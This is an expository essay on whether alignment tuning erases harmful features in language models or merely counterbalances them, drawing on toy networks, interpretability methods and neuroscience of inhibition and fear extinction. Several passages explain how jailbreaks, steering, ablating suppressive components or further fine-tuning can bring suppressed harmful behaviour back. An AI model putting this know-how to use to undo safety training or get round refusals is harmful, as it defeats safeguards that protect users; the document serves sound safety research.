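# Push-pull circuitry: does alignment tuning counterbalance harmful features or remove them?

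## What fine-tuning changes, and four ways it could stop a behaviour

The push-pull hypothesis is one explanation of why language models stop producing harmful text after their developers train them to behave well. According to the hypothesis, a model that answers politely still computes the internal signals that would lead to an insult, but other signals cancel them. The idea comes from neuroscience, where excitatory and inhibitory input to a nerve cell often match closely. Training might instead remove the circuitry that produces the insult, leave it intact but inactive, or leave it active but make a different response stronger. Reading the answers is not enough to distinguish these four possibilities, so the evidence has to come from experiments on the networks' internals.

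A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers adjust the network's billions of weights until it predicts a huge body of text well. That text includes insults, scams and weapons instructions. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the next phase, post-training or tuning, as a series of stages: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and various alignment procedures. One common alignment procedure, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses prompts that are each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen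 copy of the model from before DPO began.

That objective rewards changes only in the model's outputs, and the comparison with the frozen copy discourages any change larger than the outputs require. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, suspect that this restraint explains why DPO spread tiny adjustments over every layer of the small model they studied. This gives us some reason to expect some of what the model learned in pretraining to remain. The form in which it remains also matters, because He and colleagues found that methods which suppress a behaviour about equally well at first can differ a good deal in how long the suppression lasts under further training.

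### How a transformer adds up its answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream, and it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). At the end, the model takes the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is positive when the vectors point in similar directions, negative when they point in opposite ones, and zero when they are at right angles. These dot products, called logits, determine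 the probabilities of the next token.

The layers come in two types. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron, also known as feed-forward layers) work on each position separately, and they consist of thousands of neurons. Neuron *i* has an input vector **k**ᵢ and an output vector **v**ᵢ. Its activation *m*ᵢ depends on the dot product of **k**ᵢ with the stream, through a function that brings most negative values close to zero. The whole layer then adds to the stream

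*m*₁**v**₁ + *m*₂**v**₂ + … + *m*ₙ**v**ₙ

which is just every neuron's output vector, scaled by how active the neuron is. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, drew out what this means for a single token: a neuron raises the token's probability if the dot product of *m*ᵢ**v**ᵢ with the token's vector is positive, and lowers it if the dot product is negative.

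The same arithmetic works for a behaviour, provided that some direction **d** in the stream stands for it. Neuron *i* contributes

*m*ᵢ × (**v**ᵢ · **d**)

along that direction. The factor in brackets is a fixed property of the weights, while *m*ᵢ changes with every input. Add up all the contributions that make the behaviour more likely and the result is the push; add up those that make it less likely and the result is the pull. (Attention layers contribute in the same additive way.) The sum is a little cleaner than the reality. Transformers also rescale the stream between layers, later layers respond to what earlier ones have added, and many activation functions dip slightly below zero, so that a neuron with a harmful output vector can contribute a faint pull when its activation is negative.

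The residual stream is a sum, so whatever one layer adds stays there until another layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons do this, with output vectors that point almost opposite to their input vectors. Cancellation is therefore an ordinary operation for a transformer. But Geva and colleagues found that the MLP layers of two small pretrained models determined the next token mainly by promoting it, and much less by eliminating its competitors. The first observation is evidence for cancellation and the second for promotion, but neither is about tuned models.

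### Finding a feature and interfering with it

All of this assumes we have the direction **d**. Researchers can find it by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activity, for instance to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The classifier's learned weights form a direction. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the stream, but the model's answers may not depend on it.

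Single neurons make poor units for this work because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, attribute this mixing to networks representing more features than they have neurons, by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to undo the mixing. It learns to rebuild the model's activity from a much longer list of features, under a penalty that keeps most of them at zero on any given input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model already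 tuned for release, and on average fewer than 300 features were active on a token. Some features related to deception and dangerous content, but Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into that, since knowing about lies is different from telling them.

To compare models before and after fine-tuning, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) trained SAEs before the tuning and froze them, so that any shift in the features would come from the tuning. The overall geometry of the models' activity looked much the same afterwards, but individual features moved, including features for code in models whose tuning had nothing to do with programming.

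Three further methods interfere with a running model. Ablation sets a component's activity to zero to see what depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is an arbitrary value, and some researchers use the component's average activity instead.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its value from a different run. For example, a model might complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If pasting in part of its activity from a run on "The Louvre is in" moves the answer towards "Paris", that part carries information about the landmark. The two runs can also come from the same model before and after tuning, which isolates what the tuning did to that component.

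Steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as one of the most direct ways to find out whether a feature influences the output or is only correlated with it.

### Four networks that all answer "Sorry"

A toy network has two neurons, A and B, and a vocabulary of two words, an insult and "Sorry". The prompt is a provocation. The score for "Sorry" starts at 2, from parts of the network that do not matter here. The score for the insult is the total that A and B contribute along the insult direction.

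Before tuning, A has an activation of 3 and its output vector has a dot product of 2 with the insult direction, so it contributes 6 to the insult's score. B has an activation of 1 and a dot product of −1, so it contributes −1. The insult therefore scores 5 against 2 for "Sorry", which softmax converts to a 95% chance of the insult. Tuning then lowers that chance to 5%, which it can do in at least four ways.

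| | A's contribution to the insult | B's contribution to the insult | Insult score | "Sorry" score | Chance of insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × −1 = −1 | 5 | 2 | 95% |
| Erasure | 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × −1 = −1 | −1 | 2 | 5% |
| Bypass | 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × −1 = −1 | −1 | 2 | 5% |
| Opposition | 3 × 2 = 6 | 7 × −1 = −7 | −1 | 2 | 5% |
| Redirection | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × −1 = −1 | 5 | 8 | 5% |

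In erasure, tuning has rewritten A's output vector so that it no longer points towards the insult at all. The model cannot produce the behaviour without relearning it. In a real network, a capability may depend on thousands of neurons, so researchers cannot confirm erasure by inspecting a single vector. Instead, they measure how much training the model needs to relearn the behaviour. *DETER* (2026), for example, measures how much fine-tuning compute an adversary needs before a model performs as well as a reference model on text from the unwanted subject.

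In bypass, fine-tuning leaves A's output vector unchanged but slightly changes earlier layers, so the stream no longer lines up with A's input vector and A doesn't activate. Lee and colleagues reached this interpretation for toxic text. Copying A's old activation of 3 into the tuned network distinguishes bypass from erasure, because the insult score returns to 5 under bypass but doesn't change under erasure.

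Opposition leaves A at full strength and raises B's activation from 1 to 7, so the polite answer now depends on two large numbers nearly cancelling. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the closest evidence for opposition. It found that DPO strengthens neurons that point away from toxicity and also weakens some that point towards it.

Redirection also leaves A running, and the insult keeps its score of 5. But B's output vector now has a dot product of 6 with the direction for "Sorry", so the provocation that used to produce an insult now produces an apology. Refusal is the obvious candidate for redirection in real models. *HARC* (2026) treats harmfulness and refusal as two separate directions in the stream and reports that some jailbreaks (prompts written to get round safety training) activated at most one of them. If a model can represent a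 request as harmful without moving towards refusal, then refusal is a separate response that tuning has to connect to the right inputs.

Real tuning can combine these mechanisms. If A's contribution fell from 6 to 4 and B's went from −1 to −5, the insult would again score −1, with one third of the drop due to bypass and two thirds to opposition. Most questions about actual models are likely to be about how much each mechanism contributes.

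### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the push-pull hypothesis is that the features behind a harmful behaviour remain in the weights after tuning and could drive the behaviour again without being relearned. This rules out only erasure. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) give it good support in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They used jailbreaks to get harmful answers from aligned models, then located and zeroed the weights that those answers depended on, roughly 0.0005 to 0.001% of the total. Harmful answers dropped sharply, while most other abilities remained. Removing the weights could only have had this effect if they had survived alignment training. The training did change them, though, since they were easier to separate from the rest of the network in aligned models than in models that had only been pretrained.

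The strong form adds two claims. The first is that on prompts where the tuned model behaves well, the harmful features are still active and still push towards the behaviour about as strongly as before tuning. The second is that an active pull, which tuning added or strengthened, holds them back. The strong form rules out bypass and redirection as the main explanation, and it does not follow from the weak form. The jailbreaks Orgad and colleagues used supplied the opening words of a harmful answer or disabled refusal, and the model would produce harmful text under those conditions even if tuning had only redirected the request.

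The strong form is a hypothesis, not an established theory, pieced together from several lines of work, including research on inhibition in the brain, comparisons of neurons before and after tuning, and experiments on refusal. Even the looser, widespread view that tuning suppresses harmful tendencies and seldom removes them has evidence against it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether harmless further training would return models to their level of alignment at the end of pretraining, and found that it did not.

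The term "push-pull" can also mislead. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports a "push-pull architecture" in aligned models, meaning one group of neurons that promotes refusal and another that suppresses compliance. Both groups support the tuned behaviour. The paper also describes "opposition circuits", in which tuning works against a tendency from pretraining, and these are closer to the strong form.

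Measuring A while the tuned network answers "Sorry" would do much to distinguish the weak form from the strong form. If A is inactive, the strong form is false, but the weak form may be true. If A still contributes its 6, either opposition or redirection explains the refusal, and the next step is an intervention. The release test consists of weakening the supposed pull, adding nothing else, and checking whether the behaviour returns in proportion.

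In the toy network this means turning down B. Under opposition, halving B's output raises the insult score from −1 to 2.5, and removing B raises it to 6. The chance of an insult rises from 5% to 62% to 98%. It ends up above the original 95% because B pulled slightly against insults even before tuning. The score rises in proportion to the reduction in B, but the percentages don't, because they follow an S-shaped curve. Under erasure or bypass, removing B raises the chance of an insult only to 12%.

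The condition that nothing else be added matters because steering the stream by 6 along the insult direction would restore the insult in all four networks, including the erased one. Fine-tuning on insults could do the same. So a model that becomes abusive after harmful training or steering has not passed a release test, however easily it changed.

Redirection is harder to rule out. Turning down B in the redirected network gives 5%, 62% and 98%, the same figures as opposition. The two differ only in the score along the insult direction, which rises from 5 to 6 under redirection and from −1 to 6 under opposition. A release test therefore has to measure the harmful feature's own score as well as the answers. It cannot rely on the gap between refusal words and compliance words, which Liu and colleagues measure, because raising one side and lowering the other change the gap in the same way.

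*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that if changing a component changes a behaviour, researchers have found one way to control the behaviour, but other components might work equally well. Ablating an equal number of random neurons in the same layers at least shows whether any damage of that size would have had the same effect.

Negative results can also mislead, because networks sometimes contain backup components that become active when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. If that happened in the opposition network, removing B's pull of 7 would raise the insult score by only about 2, to just over 1. "Sorry" would still be the more likely answer, and an experimenter who looked no further would conclude that B had done little to suppress the insult.

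## How brains hold a response in check

A nerve cell, or neuron, adds up its inputs much as a transformer's residual stream adds up layer outputs. Excitatory input raises the voltage across the cell's membrane, and inhibitory input lowers it or keeps it from rising. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that becomes input to other cells. Most neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are excitatory. Jung, Choi and Kwon (2022), in *Cortical control of chandelier cells in neural codes*, put the inhibitory share at 10 to 20%. Inhibitory neurons release a chemical called GABA, while excitatory neurons mainly release glutamate.

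A single neuron can receive tens of thousands of inputs, and the ratio of excitation to inhibition normally stays about the same as the input grows or shrinks. Neuroscientists call this steady ratio E/I balance, though the two quantities need not be equal. A balanced neuron can receive a great deal of excitation and still fire rarely, so its silence doesn't show that it lacks excitatory input.

### Overall balance and detailed balance

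*Signal Gating and Detailed Balance in Networks of Model Neurons* (Vogels, 2006) introduced the term "detailed balance" for excitation and inhibition that match along each signalling pathway and not only in total. Suppose one pathway delivers 10 units of excitation and 2 of inhibition to a cell, and another delivers 10 and 18. Excitation and inhibition each total 20, so the cell is balanced overall, but activity on the first pathway alone would drive it hard. In detailed balance, each pathway delivers 10 and 10, and the cell stays quiet whichever one is active.

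Excitation and inhibition can balance overall in a brain without matching for each stimulus. Vogels, Froemke and colleagues (2013) report in *Inhibitory synaptic plasticity* that the ratio of total excitation to total inhibition in the auditory cortex of young rats is about the same as in adults. But in young rats, the amount of inhibition a tone produces has little to do with the amount of excitation it produces, while in adults the two have a correlation of about 0.7.

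Bhatia, Moza and Bhalla (2019), in *Precise excitation-inhibition balance controls gain and timing in the hippocampus*, tested how finely inhibition matches excitation. In slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory, they made neurons in one area sensitive to light. They then projected patterns of one to nine tiny squares of light onto these neurons, each pattern activating a different random handful of cells, and recorded the resulting excitatory and inhibitory currents in single neurons further along the pathway. Each neuron kept nearly the same ratio of inhibition to excitation for weak and strong patterns alike, and on average the excitation accounted for 89% of the variation in the inhibition. The inhibitory current was typically two to five times the excitatory one. Bhatia and colleagues estimated that the match held for groups of only five to ten synapses (the connections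 between neurons). Their simulations reproduced this result only if the strengths of the excitatory and inhibitory connections were matched, so averaging over many unmatched connections could not explain it.

The strong form of the push-pull hypothesis requires something like detailed balance. Tuning would have to create a pull that grows with the insult feature on the prompts that activate it. If tuning only made a model more reserved in general, insults would become rarer, but the pull would not match any particular feature.

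The term "push-pull" comes from research on the visual cortex, where it means something else. Many cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to light in one part of the scene and to dark in another. Where a flash of light excites such a cell, a dark square usually inhibits it. Kremkow, Perrinet and colleagues (2016), in *Push-Pull Receptive Field Organization and Synaptic Depression*, modelled the standard explanation, in which the inhibition comes from cells that prefer the opposite contrast. Excitation (the push) and inhibition (the pull) therefore take turns when stripes drift across the scene. They overlap more when the animal views natural scenes, but the wiring still makes them respond to opposite stimuli. If alignment tuning counterbalances harmful features in a language model, push and pull must both be strong on the same prompt. The refusal circuit that Liu and colleagues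 describe as push-pull is closer to the visual cortex, because its two groups of neurons work towards the same outcome.

### How inhibition catches up with learning

Learning upsets the balance because it strengthens some excitatory connections without at first strengthening the inhibitory connections paired with them. Vogels, Froemke and colleagues describe an experiment that showed this in the auditory cortex of adult rats. The experimenters repeatedly played a tone while stimulating a brain region involved in attention. Within about ten minutes, the excitatory input to the recorded cells had shifted towards that tone. The inhibitory input took several hours to shift too, after which the two matched again.

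Vogels, Sprekeler and colleagues (2011), in *Inhibitory plasticity balances excitation and inhibition in sensory pathways and memory networks*, showed that a simple rule for changing inhibitory synapses could account for this. Each spike from an inhibitory cell slightly weakens its synapse onto the receiving cell. If the receiving cell fires at nearly the same moment, the synapse becomes stronger instead. Averaged over many spikes, the change in the synapse's strength is roughly proportional to

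*r*ᵢ × (*r* − *ρ*)

where *r*ᵢ is the firing rate of the inhibitory cell, *r* is the firing rate of the receiving cell, and *ρ* is a target rate determined by the sizes of the two effects.

Suppose the target is 5 spikes per second, and learning has raised a cell's response to a tone to 20. The inhibitory cells that respond to the same tone are active at the same time, so their synapses onto the cell strengthen. As the cell's rate drops, the synapses strengthen more slowly, and they stop when the rate reaches 5. If the inhibition overshoots and the rate drops below 5, the synapses weaken again. An inhibitory cell that is silent during the tone has an *r*ᵢ of zero, so its synapse doesn't change. The rule produces detailed balance because it strengthens only the inhibition that is active when there is too much excitation.

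The rule does not change the excitatory connections. The cell ends up firing about as little as it did before learning, but it now receives more excitation and more inhibition. The opposition row of the toy network has the same structure. In a simulated network, the rule can make stored memories blend into the background activity, but an outside stimulus can still bring them back.

It is less certain how often real synapses follow such a rule. Luz and Shamir (2012), in *Balancing Feed-Forward Excitation and Inhibition via Hebbian Inhibitory Synaptic Plasticity*, reached a stable balance with several variants of the rule, so the exact timing may not matter much. But the 2013 review by Vogels and colleagues also covers experiments with opposite results. In the visual cortex of young rats, inhibitory synapses grew when the receiving cell was close to firing but silent, and a spike from that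 cell prevented the growth. Such a rule would quiet weakly driven cells and leave strongly driven ones alone, which would increase the contrast between them rather than balance excitation and inhibition.

### Releasing a response by inhibiting its inhibitor

A cell held in balance can become active if its excitation increases or its inhibition decreases. A decrease in inhibition is called disinhibition, and the cortex has cells that seem specialised for it. Jung and colleagues describe one such group, VIP cells, most of which connect mainly to other inhibitory cells. By their figures, VIP cells make up about 12% of inhibitory neurons, or 1 to 2% of all neurons in the cortex.

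The sequence is short. A VIP cell fires and quiets a second inhibitory cell, which had been holding back an excitatory one. If the excitatory cell was receiving 10 units of excitation and 10 of inhibition, and the VIP cell halves the inhibition, the cell now has a surplus of 5. Nothing has added any excitation. Barron (2021), in *Neural inhibition for continual learning and memory*, describes this happening during fear learning, when an electric shock quickly activates VIP cells in the auditory and prefrontal cortex. (Language models may contain features that silence other features in a comparable way.)

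Disinhibition can release a response only if something is already driving it. In *A model for structured information representation in neural networks*, Müller, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) simulated neurons under an "inhibitory lock". When the lock was removed, a neuron fired only if it was also receiving enough excitation. The release test relies on the same fact.

### A memory signal that faded and came back

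*Unmasking Latent Inhibitory Connections in Human Cortex to Reveal Dormant Cortical Memories* (Barron, Vogels and colleagues, 2016) describes what amounts to a release test on people. Participants learned to pair four abstract grey shapes, A with B and C with D. On each training trial, a shape appeared for 0.4 seconds and the participant picked its partner from the other three. Training continued until participants were about 90% accurate and responded in around 0.7 seconds.

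Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen in patches of brain that contain huge numbers of neurons, so it can't detect individual connections. Barron and colleagues got round this by relying on the fact that neurons respond less when a stimulus repeats. If learning has linked shape A to shape B, seeing A also activates some of B's neurons, so B should produce a weaker response straight after A. Their memory signal was the difference between the response to two associated shapes in a row and the response to two unrelated shapes in a row. Participants in the scanner were only looking out for unfamiliar shapes, so they had no reason to recall the pairs deliberately.

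In a pilot study with nine people and coloured shapes, the signal was significantly weaker 24 hours later (p = 0.045). Inhibitory plasticity would have this effect, since the new inhibition would stop A from activating B's neurons. But the signal would have faded in the same way if forgetting had weakened the excitatory connections, and further observation alone could not have distinguished the two explanations.

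So Barron and colleagues lowered the inhibition. This should bring the signal back if inhibition was masking the connections between A and B, but not if the connections were gone. If inhibition was masking them, the signal should also return most strongly in the people whose GABA fell furthest.

They recruited 25 people and included 21 in the main comparison. Everyone learned the grey shapes and then had two blocks of scanning, followed by two more the next day. Between the blocks on the second day, they began passing a weak current of 1 milliamp through an electrode on the scalp, over the area where a pilot had found the memory signal. The current ran for 20 minutes, and the second block started halfway through. Earlier studies had found that this technique, transcranial direct current stimulation, lowers GABA. They separately used magnetic resonance spectroscopy to estimate GABA in a two-centimetre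 cube of brain near the electrode, and found that it had fallen (p = 0.006).

The memory signal was present in the first block on day 1 (p = 0.044). It was weaker in the first block on day 2 (p = 0.034) and rose again in the block that began during stimulation (p = 0.006). The most important test compared the change between blocks on day 2 with the change between blocks on day 1, to control for the effect of time in the scanner. This interaction was significant (p = 0.010). The signal also recovered more in people whose GABA had fallen more (r = 0.486, p = 0.041). The team found no such correlation for the other 18 chemicals it measured.

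The correlation comes from only 18 people, so the true value could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8. Barron and colleagues also measured each person's recovery at the spot where it was strongest, which makes the measure more sensitive but more likely to pick up chance peaks. The timing doesn't quite fit either, because the signal had not fallen significantly by the second block on day 1, which they count as a period when balance had returned.

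The experiment had no sham condition, in which participants wear the electrodes but receive no real stimulation. Barron and colleagues argued that they didn't need one because they could compare people whose GABA changed a lot with people whose GABA hardly changed. That comparison is weaker than one with a sham group.

People were not randomly assigned to a large or small fall in GABA, and those who respond strongly to the current may differ in other ways. The direction of the result is somewhat reassuring, though, because a general rise in excitability would not obviously produce it. The memory signal is a weaker response to learned pairs, whereas stimulation slightly raised the brain's response to unrelated pairs (p = 0.043).

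Barron and colleagues simulated a network to show how lowering GABA across a whole patch of cortex could bring back one particular memory. They strengthened the excitatory connections between two groups of neurons, so that activating one group also activated the other. Inhibitory plasticity then stopped this. When they weakened every inhibitory synapse in the network by 15%, the paired groups became active together again, while background activity changed only moderately. The paired groups responded most strongly because only they had strong excitation that had been masked by inhibition.

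In a surprise test after the last scan, participants remembered the pairs about as accurately as at the end of training. But they took this test after the stimulation, so nobody knows how well they would have done while the brain signal was silent. The experiment also showed a brain signal fading, whereas in a tuned language model the behaviour disappears. It supports the idea that inhibition can mask a stored association, but gives much less reason to think that inhibition can abolish a well-learned response.

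### Inhibitory engrams and ordinary recall

An engram is the set of neurons whose changed connections store a memory. Barron, Vogels and colleagues (2017), in *Inhibitory engrams in perception and memory*, proposed that brains also build inhibitory copies of engrams, which would keep memories quiet until a drop in inhibition (disinhibition) released the relevant one. Barron's 2021 review describes evidence from songbirds that fits this proposal. Some neurons in adult birds stay silent when the bird hears the song it learned from its tutor, but respond once a drug blocks GABA, the brain's main inhibitory neurotransmitter.

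If inhibition keeps memories apart, lowering it should also cause mistakes. In *The Hippocampus and Neocortical Inhibitory Engrams Protect against Memory Interference* (2019), Koolschijn, Emir and colleagues had people learn seven associations among seven shapes on one day and a partly different set among the same shapes on the next. The background colour showed which set applied. On the third day, the researchers lowered GABA with the same kind of current. The more a person's GABA fell, the more the two memories interfered with each other in the cortex, and this interference predicted worse performance on a later memory test. Unlike in the 2016 experiment, the loss of inhibition was linked to behaviour.

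Ordinary remembering may involve a brief release of the same kind, without any current. In *Memory recall involves a transient break in excitatory-inhibitory balance*, Koolschijn, Shpektor and colleagues (2021) played people sounds they had learned to associate with pictures. When people remembered the picture, the ratio of glutamate to GABA in their visual cortex rose compared with trials on which they had forgotten it (p = 0.041). The rise appeared during the few seconds they had to answer a question, but not while the sound played or between trials. Activity in the hippocampus predicted the rise, so the hippocampus may trigger the release. In all these human studies, however, spectroscopy can't distinguish the GABA that carries signals between neurons from the GABA involved in the cells' general metabolism.

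Work on mice complicates the idea that the excitatory memory stays unchanged behind its inhibitory copy. Feitosa Tomé, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic and selective engrams emerge with memory consolidation*, simulated the 24 hours after learning. Many of the original neurons dropped out of the engram and others joined. At first the simulated memory responded to unfamiliar stimuli as well as to the right one, and it became selective only if inhibitory synapses could change. Experiments on fear memory in mice supported these predictions. The excitatory memory can therefore change while inhibition strengthens, even in the brain circuits that inspired the push-pull hypothesis.

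### Fear that disappears and returns

Fear extinction is a closer parallel to tuning because the behaviour disappears. An experimenter plays a rat a tone followed by a shock until the tone alone makes the rat freeze. The experimenter then plays the tone repeatedly without the shock, and the freezing gradually stops. It can return in several ways, which *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* (2023) describes as evidence that extinction adds a new memory that interferes with the old one. The psychologist Mark Bouton, whose work is behind much of this account, also counts rapid relearning among these ways. The animal often needs fewer shocks to become afraid again than it needed the first time.

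| How fear returns | What the experimenter does | Nearest equivalent in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Waits, then plays the tone | None, because stored weights don't change with time |
| Renewal | Plays the tone somewhere other than where extinction took place | A harmful request in an unfamiliar format |
| Reinstatement | Gives a shock without the tone, then plays the tone | Harmful text earlier in the prompt |
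| Rapid relearning | Pairs the tone with the shock again | Further training on harmful examples |

Renewal is especially informative because the animal gets no further shocks. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (2019) notes that fear returns in a new place as well as in the place where the animal first learned it. The safety learned in extinction seems to depend on its setting much more than the fear does. Alignment tuning could have the same weakness if its prompts are less varied than the pretraining text.

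All four effects show that some of the fear memory survived, which is the weak form of the push-pull hypothesis applied to animals. They don't show that the fear memory is active but held back by an opposing force while the animal sits calmly through the tone. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* also describes the tone as gaining a second meaning, safety, and says the setting helps determine which meaning applies. That sounds at least as much like redirection as like opposition. *Prefrontal-hippocampal interactions supporting the extinction of emotional memories* (2021) suggests that the brain stops the fear memory from being retrieved. If it does so early enough, the memory barely becomes active, which looks more like bypass.

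Extinction may also erase part of the memory. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* (2013) describes extinction as mostly new learning but cites evidence of erasure in some cases. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* (2020), mice learned to fear a tone. Thirty days later, some explored an open arena for five minutes, then two hours afterward had a reminder of the tone combined with extinction training. These mice later showed no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement.

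Some researchers treat a failure to recover as a sign of damage to the original memory. *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans* (2016) uses renewal to test for such damage. But very strong or very general inhibition would also prevent recovery, and the mouse study attributes its result to a lasting extinction memory. Likewise, a language model's behaviour was not fully erased if it returns without retraining, but it may only be well hidden if it does not return.

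### What does not carry over to language models

Cortical neurons connect to one another in loops. Luz and Shamir distinguish two ways in which their excitation and inhibition might become balanced. Excitatory and inhibitory cells could act on each other until the network settles into a balanced state, which does not require precisely tuned connections. Or excitation and inhibition could already match when they arrive at a cell, which does require precise tuning. A transformer processes each token in one pass through its layers, so its activity cannot settle into balance. Its earlier output does feed back in as input, but through the text rather than through connections among the neurons of a layer. Training would therefore have to tune the connections precisely to produce any balance in a transformer.

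Transformers also lack a separate class of inhibitory cells. A neuron's output vector can point towards one feature and away from another, so the same neuron can promote one behaviour and suppress a second. This makes a release test harder to run. Barron and colleagues could lower GABA without knowing which cells held the memory back, because inhibitory cells have GABA in common. A language model has no equivalent, so researchers must first identify the components that suppress the behaviour. If they miss some, the behaviour may stay hidden even though tuning only counterbalanced it.

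The location of inhibition matters in the brain, too. Chandelier cells, an inhibitory type reviewed by Jung and colleagues, connect only to the part of an excitatory cell where spikes begin. Ten to twelve of their synapses are enough to cut the cell's chance of firing by 95%, which is closer to a veto than a subtraction. In the residual stream, by contrast, a pull must be about as large as the push to cancel it.

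The two systems differ most in how they change. The rule that Vogels, Sprekeler and colleagues proposed alters only inhibitory synapses, so in their model inhibition always grows to oppose excess excitation. DPO can alter any weight in the network, so it can weaken the push as easily as it can build a pull, and its objective doesn't favour a close match between the two. Inhibitory plasticity also continues after the first correction. *Balanced networks under spike-time dependent plasticity* (2021) shows in simulations that it can restore balance even when only some of a network's neurons receive stimulation. A language model's weights stay fixed once training ends. If someone later trains the model on something else and disturbs a balance between push and pull, no ongoing process will repair it.

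## What balance predicts about fragility

If a model suppresses a harmful behaviour by counteracting it, some changes would easily upset the balance and others would not, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out which.

### Push minus pull

Let E (excitation) be the push towards a behaviour on some prompt, and I (inhibition) the pull against it. The behaviour appears when E − I exceeds a threshold of 1, which represents the strength of competing answers. If a tuned model has E = 10 and I = 12, then E − I is −2, which is 3 below the threshold.

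If the pull loses a quarter of its strength, it drops to 9 and the net score rises to 1. With any greater loss, the behaviour appears. But if push and pull shrink by the same fraction, the behaviour never appears. Halving both gives 5 − 6 = −1, and removing both gives 0.

The table compares this model with one in which tuning erased the push and one in which tuning bypassed it. For simplicity, the other two models have no pull.

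| Change | Opposition | Bypass | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull loses 30% | 1.6 (released) | 0 | 0 |
| Push and pull both lose 30% | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Experimenter adds a push of 2 | 0 | 2 (released) | 2 (released) |
| Experimenter restores the old push | −2 (already active) | 10 (released) | 0 |

Losing pull cannot bring the behaviour back in the erased model. Adding more than 1 of push does, whereas the balanced model needs more than 3 because the added push must first overcome the surplus pull. Resistance to steering is therefore not evidence of erasure.

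How fragile a balance is depends on how tight it is. The behaviour returns when the pull loses more than this fraction of its strength:

(I − E + threshold) / I

With a push of 100 and a pull of 102, the net score is −2, and losing 3% of the pull releases the behaviour. With a push of 3 and a pull of 5, the net score is also −2, but releasing the behaviour takes a loss of more than 40%. *What is the dynamical regime of cerebral cortex?* (2019) calls a balance tight if the opposing inputs are much larger than what remains after they cancel, and loose if they are similar in size to what remains. It concludes that the evidence from the cortex fits a loose balance best. So even if tuning did produce something like the balance in the brain, a slight loss of pull might not upset it.

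### Independent errors and coordinated changes

Real networks spread a behaviour over many neurons. Suppose 100 equal neurons supply the push, at 0.1 each, and another 100 supply the pull, at 0.12 each. Then give every neuron an independent random error, typically 10% of its contribution. Some errors raise the net score and others lower it, so they largely cancel. The standard deviation of the net score is

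√(100 × 0.01² + 100 × 0.012²) ≈ 0.16

The threshold is 3 away, or about 19 standard deviations. With only one neuron on each side, the same 10% errors would give a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.2²) ≈ 1.6, and the behaviour would appear about 3% of the time.

Deleting neurons at random rarely releases the behaviour, for the same reason. If each of the 200 neurons has a 50% chance of being deleted, the net score averages −1 and passes the threshold only about once in 200 attempts. Deleting only 26 pull neurons releases the behaviour every time.

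Coordinated changes don't cancel. If every push neuron gets 10% stronger and every pull neuron 10% weaker, the net score rises from −2 to 11 − 10.8 = 0.2. At 14%, the score passes the threshold, and dividing the same total push and pull among more neurons would not prevent this. Independent errors would have to be around 190% for a typical set of them to move the score that far.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same reasoning to explain why image classifiers fail on pictures with changes too small for people to notice. If every pixel changes slightly in whichever direction raises a neuron's activation, the total effect grows with the number of pixels, while random changes have an average effect of zero. Training with random noise gave almost no protection. Networks trained with two kinds of noise misread 86% and 90% of digits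 altered to fool them, compared with 89% for a network trained normally. Training on altered digits reduced the error to 18%.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that random noise must be about √d times as large as the smallest worst-case change to alter a linear classifier's answer, where d is the number of dimensions. Roughly the same holds for a nonlinear classifier if the boundary between its answers doesn't curve too sharply. The theorem is about changes to inputs, but the same geometry applies to changes to neurons whose contributions add up. With 200 neurons, √200 is about 14, which is also the ratio of 190% to 14%. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an adversary who can choose the worst change only within a random subspace. With access to 1% of the dimensions, this adversary needs a change only ten times the minimum.

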